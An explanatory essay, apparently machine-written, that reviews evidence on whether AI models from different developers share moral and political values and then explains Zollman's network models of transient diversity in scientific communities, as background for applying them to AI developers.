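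Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model that chooses benevolence 30% of the time and power 2% of the time can correlate perfectly with one that chooses them 16% and 7.6% of the time, provided the second model's rates for the other eight values are also 70% closer to 10%.

The human figures have a different problem, which is noise. Each person answered only 107 of the questions. For a value that someone chooses about 10% of the time, that leaves a sampling error of roughly 2.9 percentage points, against 0.24 points for a model that answers all 15,000. Two respondents with identical underlying priorities would then correlate at about

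$$r \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $e$ is the sampling error and $s$ is how much the true shares vary from one value to another. If $s$ is five points (an assumption for illustration), two people with exactly the same priorities would correlate at about 0.75 and two models at 0.998. People were also inconsistent. When a question came up a second time with its options reordered, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Noise of this size is very unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, so the participants really did differ from one another. But the contrast with the models looks sharper than it is.

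The questions may also account for much of the agreement. In a published example, a woman is upset because her son's father plans to take the boy to a new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, without discussing it with her first. She can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to review what they had agreed, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind her ex-partner of the family's traditions. Most sensible advisers would probably suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If the action written for benevolence is usually better advice than the one written for power, models will rank the values in the same order because they can all identify good advice. The average of the 47 people correlated with the average of the models at 0.99, which fits this explanation.

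The same ten models also filled in a standard questionnaire, rating how well short descriptions of people fitted them. Their answers were less uniform here. Gemini's correlated with the other models' at an average of 0.70, while every pair that didn't include Gemini scored above 0.85. The models' answers were also a poor guide to their choices in the dilemmas, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. So comparing how models describe themselves is not a substitute for comparing the advice they give.

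### The hero who punched a friend

Comparing models on more items is a harder test of their agreement than comparing ten averages, which leave out most of the detail. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, described 160 imaginary people by two past actions each, and asked ten models from nine developers which of two people was morally better. Each model made 1,200 choices. The team converted these into ratings with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players from their wins and losses. The 160 ratings had an average correlation of 0.939 across all pairs of models, and the lowest correlation for any pair was 0.904.

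Much of this agreement is about easy cases. Some of the imaginary people had done two terrible things and others two heroic ones, and models could rank those alike without a common source. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted each person's rating from the same model's separate ratings of the two actions. The differences between actual and predicted ratings still correlated between models at 0.565 on average. Each rating rests on only about 15 comparisons, so noise probably makes the models look less alike on this measure than they are.

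The models all give extra credit for a great deed. For example, all ten tended to rate people who ran into a burning building to save a stranger but once punched a friend in an argument above people who returned a lost wallet and did one other small kindness, even though the separate ratings of the actions added up to nearly the same total.

People are divided about such comparisons. When 25 participants judged five of them, the majorities ranged from 56% to 72%, and two participants picked at random agreed about half the time. All ten models chose the same person as each other in every comparison. If each model had chosen like a randomly picked participant, the chance of all ten agreeing on any single comparison would be about 1%.

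The five unanimous results suggest that a human disagreement has disappeared in the models, much as training on majority preferences turned 73% into 99% in the father's case, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model's rating pools many choices, so a model that slightly favours the hero counts the same as one that always picks him. The five comparisons are also versions of a single trade-off, and the models sided with the human majority on each.

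### Verdicts on the same quarrels

Models look much less alike when they have to say who is in the wrong. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. Thirteen models judged each story twice, once in English and once in Chinese translation.

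The models blamed between 27.5% (Nvidia's Nemotron) and 54.9% (Baidu's Ernie) of storytellers in English, and between 14.8% (Moonshot's Kimi) and 61.0% (Google's Gemini) in Chinese. Kimi and Gemini therefore disagreed on at least 46% of the stories in Chinese. The true figure could be higher, because Kimi may have blamed some storytellers whom Gemini did not.

Huang and colleagues also tested four of these models, using some posts from the same forum. On that test, every pair of the four correlated at 0.99 or more.

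| Model | Blamed the storyteller, English | Blamed the storyteller, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.0% | 38.6% |

Reddit users blamed the storyteller in 53.6% of the cases, so all four models were more lenient than the forum. Of the 13 models, only Ernie was harsher in English. Models from different developers thus share a direction here, towards leniency, while differing widely in how far they go. (The people who vote on that forum are hardly a representative sample of humanity, and may simply be unusually severe.)

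Two models can blame people at different rates and still have the same priorities. Suppose one model blames 61 of 100 storytellers and another blames only 15 of those 61. The models could rank the 100 stories in the same order from most to least blameworthy, and differ only in how blameworthy a story must be before they blame the storyteller. Yet they would give the same verdict on just 54 stories, compared with about 42 if each had picked its 61 or 15 storytellers at random.

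Li and colleagues found a similar pattern within single models. When a model switched languages, its verdicts became harsher or more lenient, but it gave concerns such as care, loyalty and equality much the same relative weight. They did not test whether the same pattern explains the gaps between developers. If all models weigh considerations alike and differ only in severity, users get a variety of verdicts, but no developer is trying out different priorities.

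### Left-wing, or two kinds of left-wing

Results on political and national leanings are equally mixed, in large part because models that look the same on a coarse scale can differ on a finer one. For *The seven segments and AI*, the British research organisation More in Common gave five chatbots the quiz it uses to sort the public into seven groups by social attitudes. All five came out on the left, but they fell into two different groups. ChatGPT and Gemini were both placed in the most left-leaning group, the Progressive Activists, while Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were all three placed in another.

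Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* describes a study that found a different division among the model versions available in February 2025. Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek put more emphasis on following rules, while other models put more on thinking and acting for oneself. Those three models come from France, the United States and China, so a developer's home country doesn't explain the split. Huang and colleagues, testing mostly later models, found self-direction near the top for nearly all of them. The models may have changed between the two studies, or the tests may have measured different things.

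Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral to rate democratic and authoritarian countries and their leaders, and found that the models' national biases differed. A newer project, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, suggests that models' values are more alike. Its researchers made models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, with questions such as whose growing influence they would welcome more. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the choices. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, cites the dashboard as evidence that the models' rankings are almost identical. On the dashboard's front page, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) report "clear differences in who AIs favor", but this refers to the gaps between favoured and disfavoured people, companies and countries, not between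 models.

These two findings can also both be true, because two models might put 50 countries in the same order even if one rates every country two points higher. Ratings would show that difference, but forced choices between countries show only the order.

The most detailed evidence that models from different developers hold different values comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*. According to *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, the data contains 43,960 questions, each of which gives a model the chance to express two different values, and an automated grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each one. The questions cover 3,302 values, some as specific as "dramatic craft" and "copyright respect", so there are many on which developers' models could differ.

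The study found clear differences by developer on dilemmas where leading models disagree, so it doesn't show how often models disagree in general. Its list of values also came from what Claude expresses in real conversations, so it may miss distinctions that are more important in other developers' models. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used the scores to rank each model's values. These rankings sometimes predicted behaviour elsewhere, in settings unrelated to safety, but not consistently.

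### Time is a river

Other research compares models' answers to open-ended requests, for which the researchers supply no options. In the best-known study, Artificial Hivemind (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. On a broader set of prompts, they found that answers resembled one another both within a single model and across models from different developers.

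Jiang and colleagues measured how similar two answers were with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Two lists, treated as vectors, have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The researchers counted pairs above 0.8 as strikingly alike. For comparison, pairs of answers to different prompts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

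Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy to beat. An answer about a fictional religion will look unlike an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length and a tone, so they would score high even if different people had written them independently. The team therefore took answers from the original study and looked at pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used both a language model and a clustering algorithm to identify which ideas were different.

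| Pairs of answers | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, original study | 81% | 61% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 54% | 20% |

Only about 0.05% of pairs of answers to different prompts score above 0.8 for similarity, so 61% looks very high by comparison. When the baseline is pairs with different ideas, 61% is two to three times as high as expected. Some similarity therefore remains after this correction, but much of what the original study measured comes from answering the same question.

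Such a measure would be poor at detecting differences in values. The two answers about the father take opposite sides, but an embedding model would probably rate them as similar because they discuss the same falls and the same family. High similarity between two developers' answers is therefore weak evidence that their models would give the daughter the same advice.

The reanalysis still found little variety in models' metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to, and found a river in 90% of the first study's answers and in 80% of answers from 15 newer models. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They dispute the first study's description of two clusters, the river and the weaver. The weaver accounted for only about 3% of that study's answers, so they describe the pattern as one favourite and a long tail of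 rare answers. They also object that the first study didn't compare models with people, who might choose "time is a river" nearly as often because it is one of the oldest metaphors. When the team tried to collect human answers to check, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and discarded them.

The first study's best measure was of how distinct the developers' models are from one another. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 most similar answers among all 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own way of answering, and from about 22 of the 25 if the model made no difference. The actual number was about eight, which is closer to distinct models than to interchangeable ones, though it is hard to call it high or low without knowing what 25 varied human writers would produce.

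### A comparison with people

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for single-word answers. He gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded American students' first answers around 2004, before chatbots could have influenced them. In those categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The gap remained when Parikh counted each model only once, so that a model repeating itself couldn't inflate the total.

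This provides the human baseline that the Hivemind study lacked, and it shows that models from many developers agree far more than people do. But it covers categories such as trees and tools, and the category closest to values was among the most varied of all 96. When asked to name a virtue, models gave their most common answer, honesty, only 23% of the time. Naming a virtue is very different from acting on it, but the result suggests that models can be alike in some ways without being alike in others.

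The results also depend on how researchers run the models. Of 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional words with it on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request to ask for a poet's startling imagery, or to tell the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. Asking for something unusual may only partly reduce the similarity, though. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were either durian or rambutan.

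The premise says that models *grow* alike, and most comparisons are snapshots. Parikh's data cover several years of releases. He scored each answer by its surprisal,

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is roughly the share of other models' answers that match it. An answer that half of them give scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. Google's Gemini models fell from 2.11 bits to 1.13 over successive releases, and the GPT, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude reached the lowest score of any model, 1.00, with Opus 4.5, and then several later Claude models moved away from the common answers again, with Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Once Parikh compared only models of the same size class, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. So four developers' models have moved towards the rest, on a test of single words, and nobody can yet say from these data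 that models in general are doing so.

### Choosing a yardstick

How similar the models' values appear in each of these studies depends heavily on what the models are compared with. Nearly any two competent models will look alike when compared with random choice. People are a better baseline, provided that each person answers enough questions and that the questions are not the easy kind that Jo and colleagues warned about.

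It also helps to compare models from the same developer. Anthropic has found that the values Claude expresses vary between Claude models, as each has had slightly different character training. If two versions of Claude differ as much as Claude and Gemini do, the difference between Claude and Gemini isn't good evidence that the two companies have distinct values. A single model's answers can also vary with the language. Ernie blamed 54.9% of the storytellers in English and 30.9% in Chinese. That 24-point gap is nearly as wide as the 27-point gap between the highest and lowest rates among the 13 models in English.

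The most useful tests for premature convergence use contested cases and report a result for each one, because they show whether anyone is trying the alternatives. By that standard, the near-perfect correlations between ten-value averages are weak support for the premise that models share the same values. The unanimous verdicts on the flawed hero are stronger support, though narrow. The blame rates count against the premise to the extent that they reflect different priorities and not just different degrees of severity. Overall, the evidence suggests that models broadly agree on which considerations matter but differ in what they conclude from them.

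### Likeness without a common source of feedback

Even if models from different developers were identical, that would not show that shared feedback was the cause. Training on the same web text or market pressure could also make them alike, and models might give the same answer simply because they understood the question.

Zhang and colleagues' results hint at that last possibility. The ten frontier models' ratings of imaginary people correlated at 0.939 with one another, but an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters correlated with them at only 0.772. Perhaps the frontier developers share sources that weren't used for the older model. But it is at least as likely that a small model makes more random errors in interpreting the descriptions.

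Comparing a model at different stages of its training gives better evidence about causes. Parikh did this for the open OLMo models, whose makers publish a copy after each stage. The largest version gave the word the other models gave most often 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after instruction tuning, and 58% after preference training with DPO. Part of the first increase reflects learning to answer a question at all. Preference training added little, so the result fits influence through borrowed instruction-tuning answers better than influence through preference data.

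One answer clearly came from later training. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of the 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. In some of those, a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word. Parikh did not test whether removing the word from the data would change the answer, so the data is only a plausible explanation.

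A shared base model doesn't fully determine a model's answers either. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, yet their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. DeepSeek had changed the later training, and the newer model became one of the least conventional of the 105 models.

Shared quirks are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, which models can reach independently. Parikh found that models from one family share particular rare words more often than their overall use of rare words would predict. Of the 93 models with another member of their family in the study, 56 were most similar to a model from their own family, compared with an expected 43.

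The equivalent for values would be an unusual stance that appears in models with a common source but not in others. GPT-3.5's habit of refusing to take a position on political topics, which models trained on WildChat picked up, comes close. A preference for benevolence over power doesn't qualify, because people on average share it, and neither does a fondness for heroes. To look for such stances across the industry, researchers would need frontier developers to disclose their training data.

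## The model of transient diversity in scientific communities

The fourth premise is that agreeing too early tends to leave a community with a worse option. Shared values across developers' models would do little harm if they were good, but this premise gives a reason to doubt that they would be. It draws on *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), in which the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities of researchers. He found that in some conditions such a community reaches the truth more often when its members know less about one another's results.

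### Two unlucky trials

Zollman begins with four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They already know how often the old treatment works, so they can learn which is better only by using the new one. Each researcher starts with her own estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Two of them, C and D, favor the new treatment and try it, while A and B stay with the old one.

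Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly badly. Each bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who sees one of these results should multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

| Researcher | Estimate at the start | After seeing both trials | After seeing only her own |
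|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the four share their results, every estimate falls below one half and all of them use the old treatment from then on. They get no more evidence about the new treatment, so they never learn that it is better. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), although nobody has reasoned badly. If D had not heard about C's trial, she would have kept using the new treatment.

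Extending the example slightly shows how the others could then recover. Suppose the four sit in a ring, with C and D on opposite sides, and each sees only her own results and her two neighbors'. A and B see both bad trials and C sees her own, so all three use the old treatment. D, at 0.56, keeps testing. If her later trials have the same chances of going well or badly, B will switch once D has had three more good results than bad ones. D has about a 42% chance of getting that far before she gives up. C can't see D's results, but she can see B's, so good results can reach her too.

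### The model as a procedure

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the general version of the model in 1998. Zollman used it to simulate small communities of researchers, or agents, who choose between a known option and an uncertain one that is in fact better.

1. Give each agent a random credence, between 0 and 1, that the uncertain option is better.
2. Have each agent use the option she thinks better a fixed number of times.
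3. Show each agent her own results and those of her neighbours, the agents she has a link to.
4. Update each agent's credence by Bayes' rule.
5. Repeat from step 2 until everyone has dropped the uncertain option, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

The known option succeeds half the time. The agents know that the uncertain one succeeds either slightly more often, at a rate $p$, or slightly less often, at $1-p$. If someone tries it $n$ times and it succeeds $k$ times, an agent who sees this moves from credence $c$ to credence $c'$ as follows:

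$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), which later reran Zollman's simulations, reports that the originals set $p$ at 0.501 and $n$ at 1,000. The expected result, 501 successes, multiplies an agent's odds by only 1.008, and chance commonly moves the count by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of batches from the better option therefore contain more failures than successes, which makes everyone who sees them less confident in that option.

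In this model, the only mistake that can last is wrongly rejecting the uncertain option. An agent who does so stops collecting evidence about it and can get more only from her neighbours. If she wrongly favours it instead, she keeps using it and so collects the evidence that will correct her. When Zollman made the known option the better one, his communities always learned that it was better.

These results depend on the assumption that work on the known option reveals nothing about the other. Bala and Goyal compared their model to African farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed. The assumption is reasonable there, since another harvest of the old crop gives no information about the new one's yield. If experiments on one theory also tested its rival, a community that abandoned the rival could still discover its mistake. The agents are also a little naive, because they learn from their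 neighbours' results but not from their choices. An agent never infers that a neighbour who persists with the uncertain option may have seen good results elsewhere.

### The ring, the wheel and the complete network

Zollman compared three ways of linking the agents. In a ring (he calls it a cycle), each agent sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one agent is also linked to all the others. In a complete network, every agent sees every other agent's results.

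The model includes the wheel because of a puzzling result by Bala and Goyal. They proved that an infinitely long line of agents, each seeing only her neighbors, is certain to find the better option, under mild assumptions about the agents' initial beliefs. When they added a "royal family" of a few agents whom everyone could see, success was no longer certain, because unlucky results in the royal family could mislead the whole population at once.

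Zollman ran each of his small networks 10,000 times. At every size he tried, the ring found the better option most often, then the wheel, then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. He warns against reading much into the exact success rates, since they change with the payoffs.

He then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Those with six found the better option about 80% to 90% of the time, and their average time to do so ranged from a few hundred rounds to well over a thousand. The best predictor of accuracy was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. In four of the five most accurate networks, removing any link would have split the community in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Having one very well-connected member made no difference by itself, which suggests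 that the wheel does worse than the ring because it has more links, not because it has a royal family.

Less connected networks can take much longer to agree. With 100 agents and otherwise the same settings, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds to agree. The ring succeeded every time, an improvement of less than one percentage point, but took an average of 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

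### Why the keenest member matters

The complete network's success rate follows, to a good approximation, from a short calculation. Everyone sees the same evidence, so the last person to give up on the uncertain option is whoever started with the highest credence in it. Call that credence $m$. She gives up when the evidence against the option outweighs her starting odds of $m/(1-m)$. If the option is really better and each batch of results moves opinion only slightly, evidence that misleading turns up sooner or later with probability

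$$\frac{1-m}{m}$$

A keenest member who starts at 0.66 will give up in about half of all runs, and one who starts at 0.99 in about one run in a hundred. Averaging over random starting credences for $N$ agents, including the cases in which nobody starts above one half, gives a failure rate of

$$\frac{1 - 2^{-(N-1)}}{N-1}$$

This is 19% for six agents, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred. The simulated failure rate for a hundred agents was 0.88%. A large community is safer mainly because it is likely to include someone who is almost certain of the truth from the start, even if she has little reason to be.

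The same reasoning explains how a sparse network helps. Suppose six researchers never communicated. Each would abandon the better option only after her own run of bad luck, so the chance that at least one stayed with it would be about 89%, compared with 81% if they shared everything. But on average fewer than a third would end up holding the right view, because anyone who was right couldn't tell the others. A ring preserves some of that independence while still letting evidence for the better option spread slowly.

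Zollman's records of individual runs fit this account. He compared the complete network of six agents with the most accurate network of that size. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents switched options in the complete network as in the other. When only one agent was still testing the better option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no one testing it in the next round.

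### The peptic ulcer case

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, with a case from medicine that he thought it might explain. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A rival theory was that excess acid causes them, and both theories had supporters for decades. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He concluded that earlier sightings were contamination.

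Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. A silver stain would have worked, but doctors used it mainly on nerve tissue and he had no particular reason to try it. On the usual account, almost everyone stopped looking because of his study. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he could not publish his results and was eventually fined. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria again, using a silver stain. His colleague Barry Marshall later swallowed some to prove that they cause disease, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

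If that account is right, the case closely resembles the two unlucky trials. One convincing but misleading result reached everyone, and the people who might have corrected it turned to the other theory. Zollman suggests that medicine might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's paper, or if more of them had refused to believe it.

Historians of science have since questioned the account. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) used digital text analysis to check whether Palmer's study had the influence that philosophers attributed to it. The 2021 paper concludes that the episode doesn't illustrate harm from too much communication, and adds that other historical examples may be hard to find. This seriously weakens the support for the fourth premise, since the episode was its best-known case. Researchers did abandon the bacterial theory too early, so something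 may still have gone wrong in the same general way. But if Palmer's paper didn't turn them against the theory, withholding the paper wouldn't have helped.

### Stubborn researchers

The second version of the model drops the known option, so agents are unsure about both options, and either can have any success rate. Each agent's opinion of an option depends on two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of imagined past successes and failures. She estimates the success rate as α/(α + β), and adds each real success to α and each real failure to β.

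The larger α and β are, the more stubborn the agent is. Suppose one agent starts with both at 2 and another starts with both at 2,000. Each expects the option to succeed half the time. After 1,000 trials with 480 successes, the first agent's estimate falls to 0.480 and the second's only to 0.496.

Zollman first drew α and β at random from between 0 and 4, so that a single batch of results could easily change an agent's mind. The ring again did best and the complete network worst. Then, with seven agents, he raised the upper limit into the thousands. The order stayed the same for limits up to about 1,000. At around 3,000 the three networks did about equally well, and beyond that the order reversed, with the complete network doing by far the best.

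Stubborn agents don't drop an option after a few bad results, so a complete network of them no longer gives up too soon, and its members benefit from seeing all the evidence. Stubborn agents in a ring see too little evidence to overcome their starting opinions. Many of these communities still disagreed when the simulation ended after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Some of them would presumably have agreed eventually, so the exact level of stubbornness at which the complete network starts to outperform the ring depends on his deadline, but a real community would be unlikely to wait longer.

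He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Either sparse communication or stubbornness can provide it, but together they make the disagreement last too long. He remarks that if ulcer researchers had been both ill-informed and dogmatic, they might still be arguing about bacteria.

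### Other ways to keep alternatives alive

Sparse communication and stubbornness both work by delaying the point when everyone has stopped testing an option. Anything else that delays it should help too. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated aids to group problem-solving work this way, from people's reluctance to change their habits to errors in passing on what they know.

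The most direct way to maintain diversity is to keep experimenting. In 2016 Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled communities of eight agents who usually chose the option with the best record so far but tried the other one a fixed share of the time. The worse option always paid nothing. The better one paid 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so it often paid far less than zero. Agents connected in a ring earned more than those in a complete network when they rarely experimented, but less when they experimented often. Frequent experimenters keep producing evidence about both options whatever they believe, so there is little reason to limit how much of it they see.

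Experiments also reduce a community's earnings once everyone knows which option is better. A community that then spends 5% of its rounds on the worse option earns an average of 0.95, and one that spends 35% earns 0.65. Experimenting less as the evidence accumulates would reduce this loss. But an agent who cares only about her own results would rather read about a colleague's experiments than do her own, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody experiments. Kummerfeld and Zollman therefore saw a role for funding agencies in paying for work that individual scientists would avoid.

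In other models, diversity comes from bias, distrust or ignored evidence. Gabriel and O'Connor gave agents a mild confirmation bias, which made them more likely to accept evidence that fitted their existing beliefs. The community did better than one without the bias because its members gave up on options more slowly. Fazelpour and Steel found a similar improvement from moderate distrust between two groups. In Wu's model, a dominant group ignores evidence from a marginalised group, which still listens to everybody. The dominant group learns slowly and so keeps testing for longer, and the marginalised group reaches the truth more often because it sees all the results. Companies that read published science but keep their own findings secret have the same advantage as the marginalised group.

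Nobody would recommend most of these mechanisms. When one group ignores another, it treats people unjustly and wastes what they know. The ignored group benefits only by having more accurate beliefs, and gets no credit for them. Stronger forms of these mechanisms also do damage. In the basic model the agents always end up agreeing, on the truth or on an error, as Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) explain in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*. When agents discount evidence from people who disagree with them, the community can instead split into camps that never agree. The diversity is then no longer transient, and one camp keeps using the worse option indefinitely.

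Grants for unpopular research look more practical. A funding agency can put most of its money into the leading theory and a small amount into its rivals. Some philosophers favour partial lotteries when experts can't agree on which rivals are promising. These grants let research on the alternatives continue without hiding anyone's results. They work less well if specialised equipment ties a laboratory to one approach. Ethics also limits their use in medicine, because doctors shouldn't give patients a treatment they believe to be worse in order to keep a theory under study.

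Brief isolation can also be useful. The four teams that turned the Event Horizon Telescope's data into a picture of a black hole worked separately, with different methods, before comparing their images. They did this to stop one team's mistake from spreading to the others, which is slightly different from preserving a rival theory. They lost little by it because the isolation was temporary.

### Agents that hold two theories at once

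In all these models, a community holds several views because its members disagree. A single member could also hold several views. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate such agents in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* They take the idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who thought that a theory's failures often become visible only when someone compares it with a rival.

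Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. The phlogiston theory held that burning things release a substance and so lose mass, while the oxygen theory held that they absorb something from the air and so can gain mass. A pluralist agent keeps both theories, with a set of beliefs about what each predicts and a separate degree of support for one over the other. A monist agent has a single set of beliefs about the measurements and adjusts it as evidence comes in.

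In one experiment, eight agents could observe only how much gas a burning object absorbed, and eight others only how its mass changed. The simulated world followed the oxygen theory. When pluralist agents told each other what each theory predicted, but not which theory they favoured, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. The mass observers had the decisive evidence, and sharing their support conveyed its strength to the agents who couldn't observe it.

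The experiment leaves out the feature that makes communication dangerous in Zollman's model, so it isn't good evidence that more communication is better. Hallgren and colleagues' agents receive the same observations whichever theory they favour, so they can't cut off the evidence by changing their minds. The experiment does show that two groups can exchange predictions freely and still disagree about which theory is right, so a community that wanted to preserve disagreement for a while could share some kinds of information and hold back others. Because the simulation includes only two theories, both fixed in advance, it doesn't test whether pluralists would be better at finding a third.

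### When less communication helps

Zollman wrote in 2007 that his three networks kept the same order whatever settings he chose. Rosenstock and colleagues tested a much wider range of settings. They called the difference between the ring's success rate and the complete network's the "Zollman effect", and found that it often vanishes. The table shows their results for ten agents as the better option becomes easier to recognise, and how often a batch of 1,000 trials contains more failures than successes by chance alone.

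| Success rate of the better option | Batches that point the wrong way | Zollman effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | Largest |
| 0.51 | 25% | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | None |

At a success rate of 0.525, one typical batch multiplies an agent's odds by about 150, so the complete network almost never goes wrong and the ring is only slower. The effect also shrank in large communities, because of the keenest member's odds, and when agents collected more data before each decision. At a success rate of 0.51, about 35% of batches of ten trials point the wrong way, compared with only 2% of batches of 10,000.

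Agents need about the same total amount of data to reach agreement whatever the batch size, but batch size affects how often they reconsider, and therefore how many chances they have to give up after a short unlucky run. A rule against changing course until enough results are in would protect them just as well as not hearing from each other. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer such rules, or some stubbornness or experimentation, to cutting communication. They point out that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data exactly when good data is scarce.

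Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's own models, so he may have ranked the networks correctly, with a difference too small to detect. The effect does reverse in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, where the gap between the networks also shrank as the better option became more obviously better. They conclude that people should be less confident that real communities suffer from too much communication, because nobody knows which model settings resemble a real community. They are much more confident that communities need transient diversity, since this held in all the models they examined.

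Changing the model's structure makes the result even less certain. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, altered how Zollman's 2010 model represents a theory's success and how scientists interact and choose what to work on. Whether links between scientists helped or hurt, and by how much, then depended heavily on the conditions. Such dependence may also explain some of the disagreement in the wider literature. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, still describe findings as contradictory on which networks best solve complex problems.

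The difficulty of the problem also matters in models built quite differently. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) simulated scientists exploring a landscape of possible approaches and found that variety in how they learn helps only if the problem is hard enough. There is also a little evidence from people. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had groups search a space for the highest payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

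A community also has to spread a good answer once somebody finds it, and sparse links slow that down. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) studied this conflict in simulations and proposed a compromise in which semi-isolated groups pursue different solutions while the links between them let the best one spread. The ring of four works on the same principle, because D's persistence keeps a different solution alive and B's view of both C and D lets the better one spread.

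Less communication therefore does more good than harm only in a fairly narrow set of circumstances. People must be able to learn about an option only by using it, and must tend to drop it as soon as it looks worse. The evidence must be noisy enough, and the community small enough, for a few bad results to make everyone abandon the option. Accuracy must matter more than speed, and some communication links must remain. Even then, a community can usually do at least as well by sharing everything if its members are willing to keep testing an option that looks slightly worse. These findings apply to AI developers only to the extent that they resemble the agents, and developers can copy one another's finished models as well as one another's evidence.

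## Developers as the learners in the model

The agents in Zollman's model share only the results of their trials. Developers also share judges, datasets and finished models, so his findings may not apply to them. That depends on what each part of his model would represent, and on what happens when developers share things other than results.

### What each part would stand for

Suppose developers are considering two ways to train a model for questions like the one about the father. The familiar way is to train on the answers most annotators prefer. The new way is to write a charter requiring the model to find out more about the family, such as why the father keeps falling, before it recommends anything. Some developers try the charter, others don't, and each hears something about the others' results.

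| In the model | Among developers | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | A developer | A developer answers to customers and investors, and can train several models at once |
| Two fixed options | Approaches to a model's values | There are many approaches, and developers can mix and improve them |
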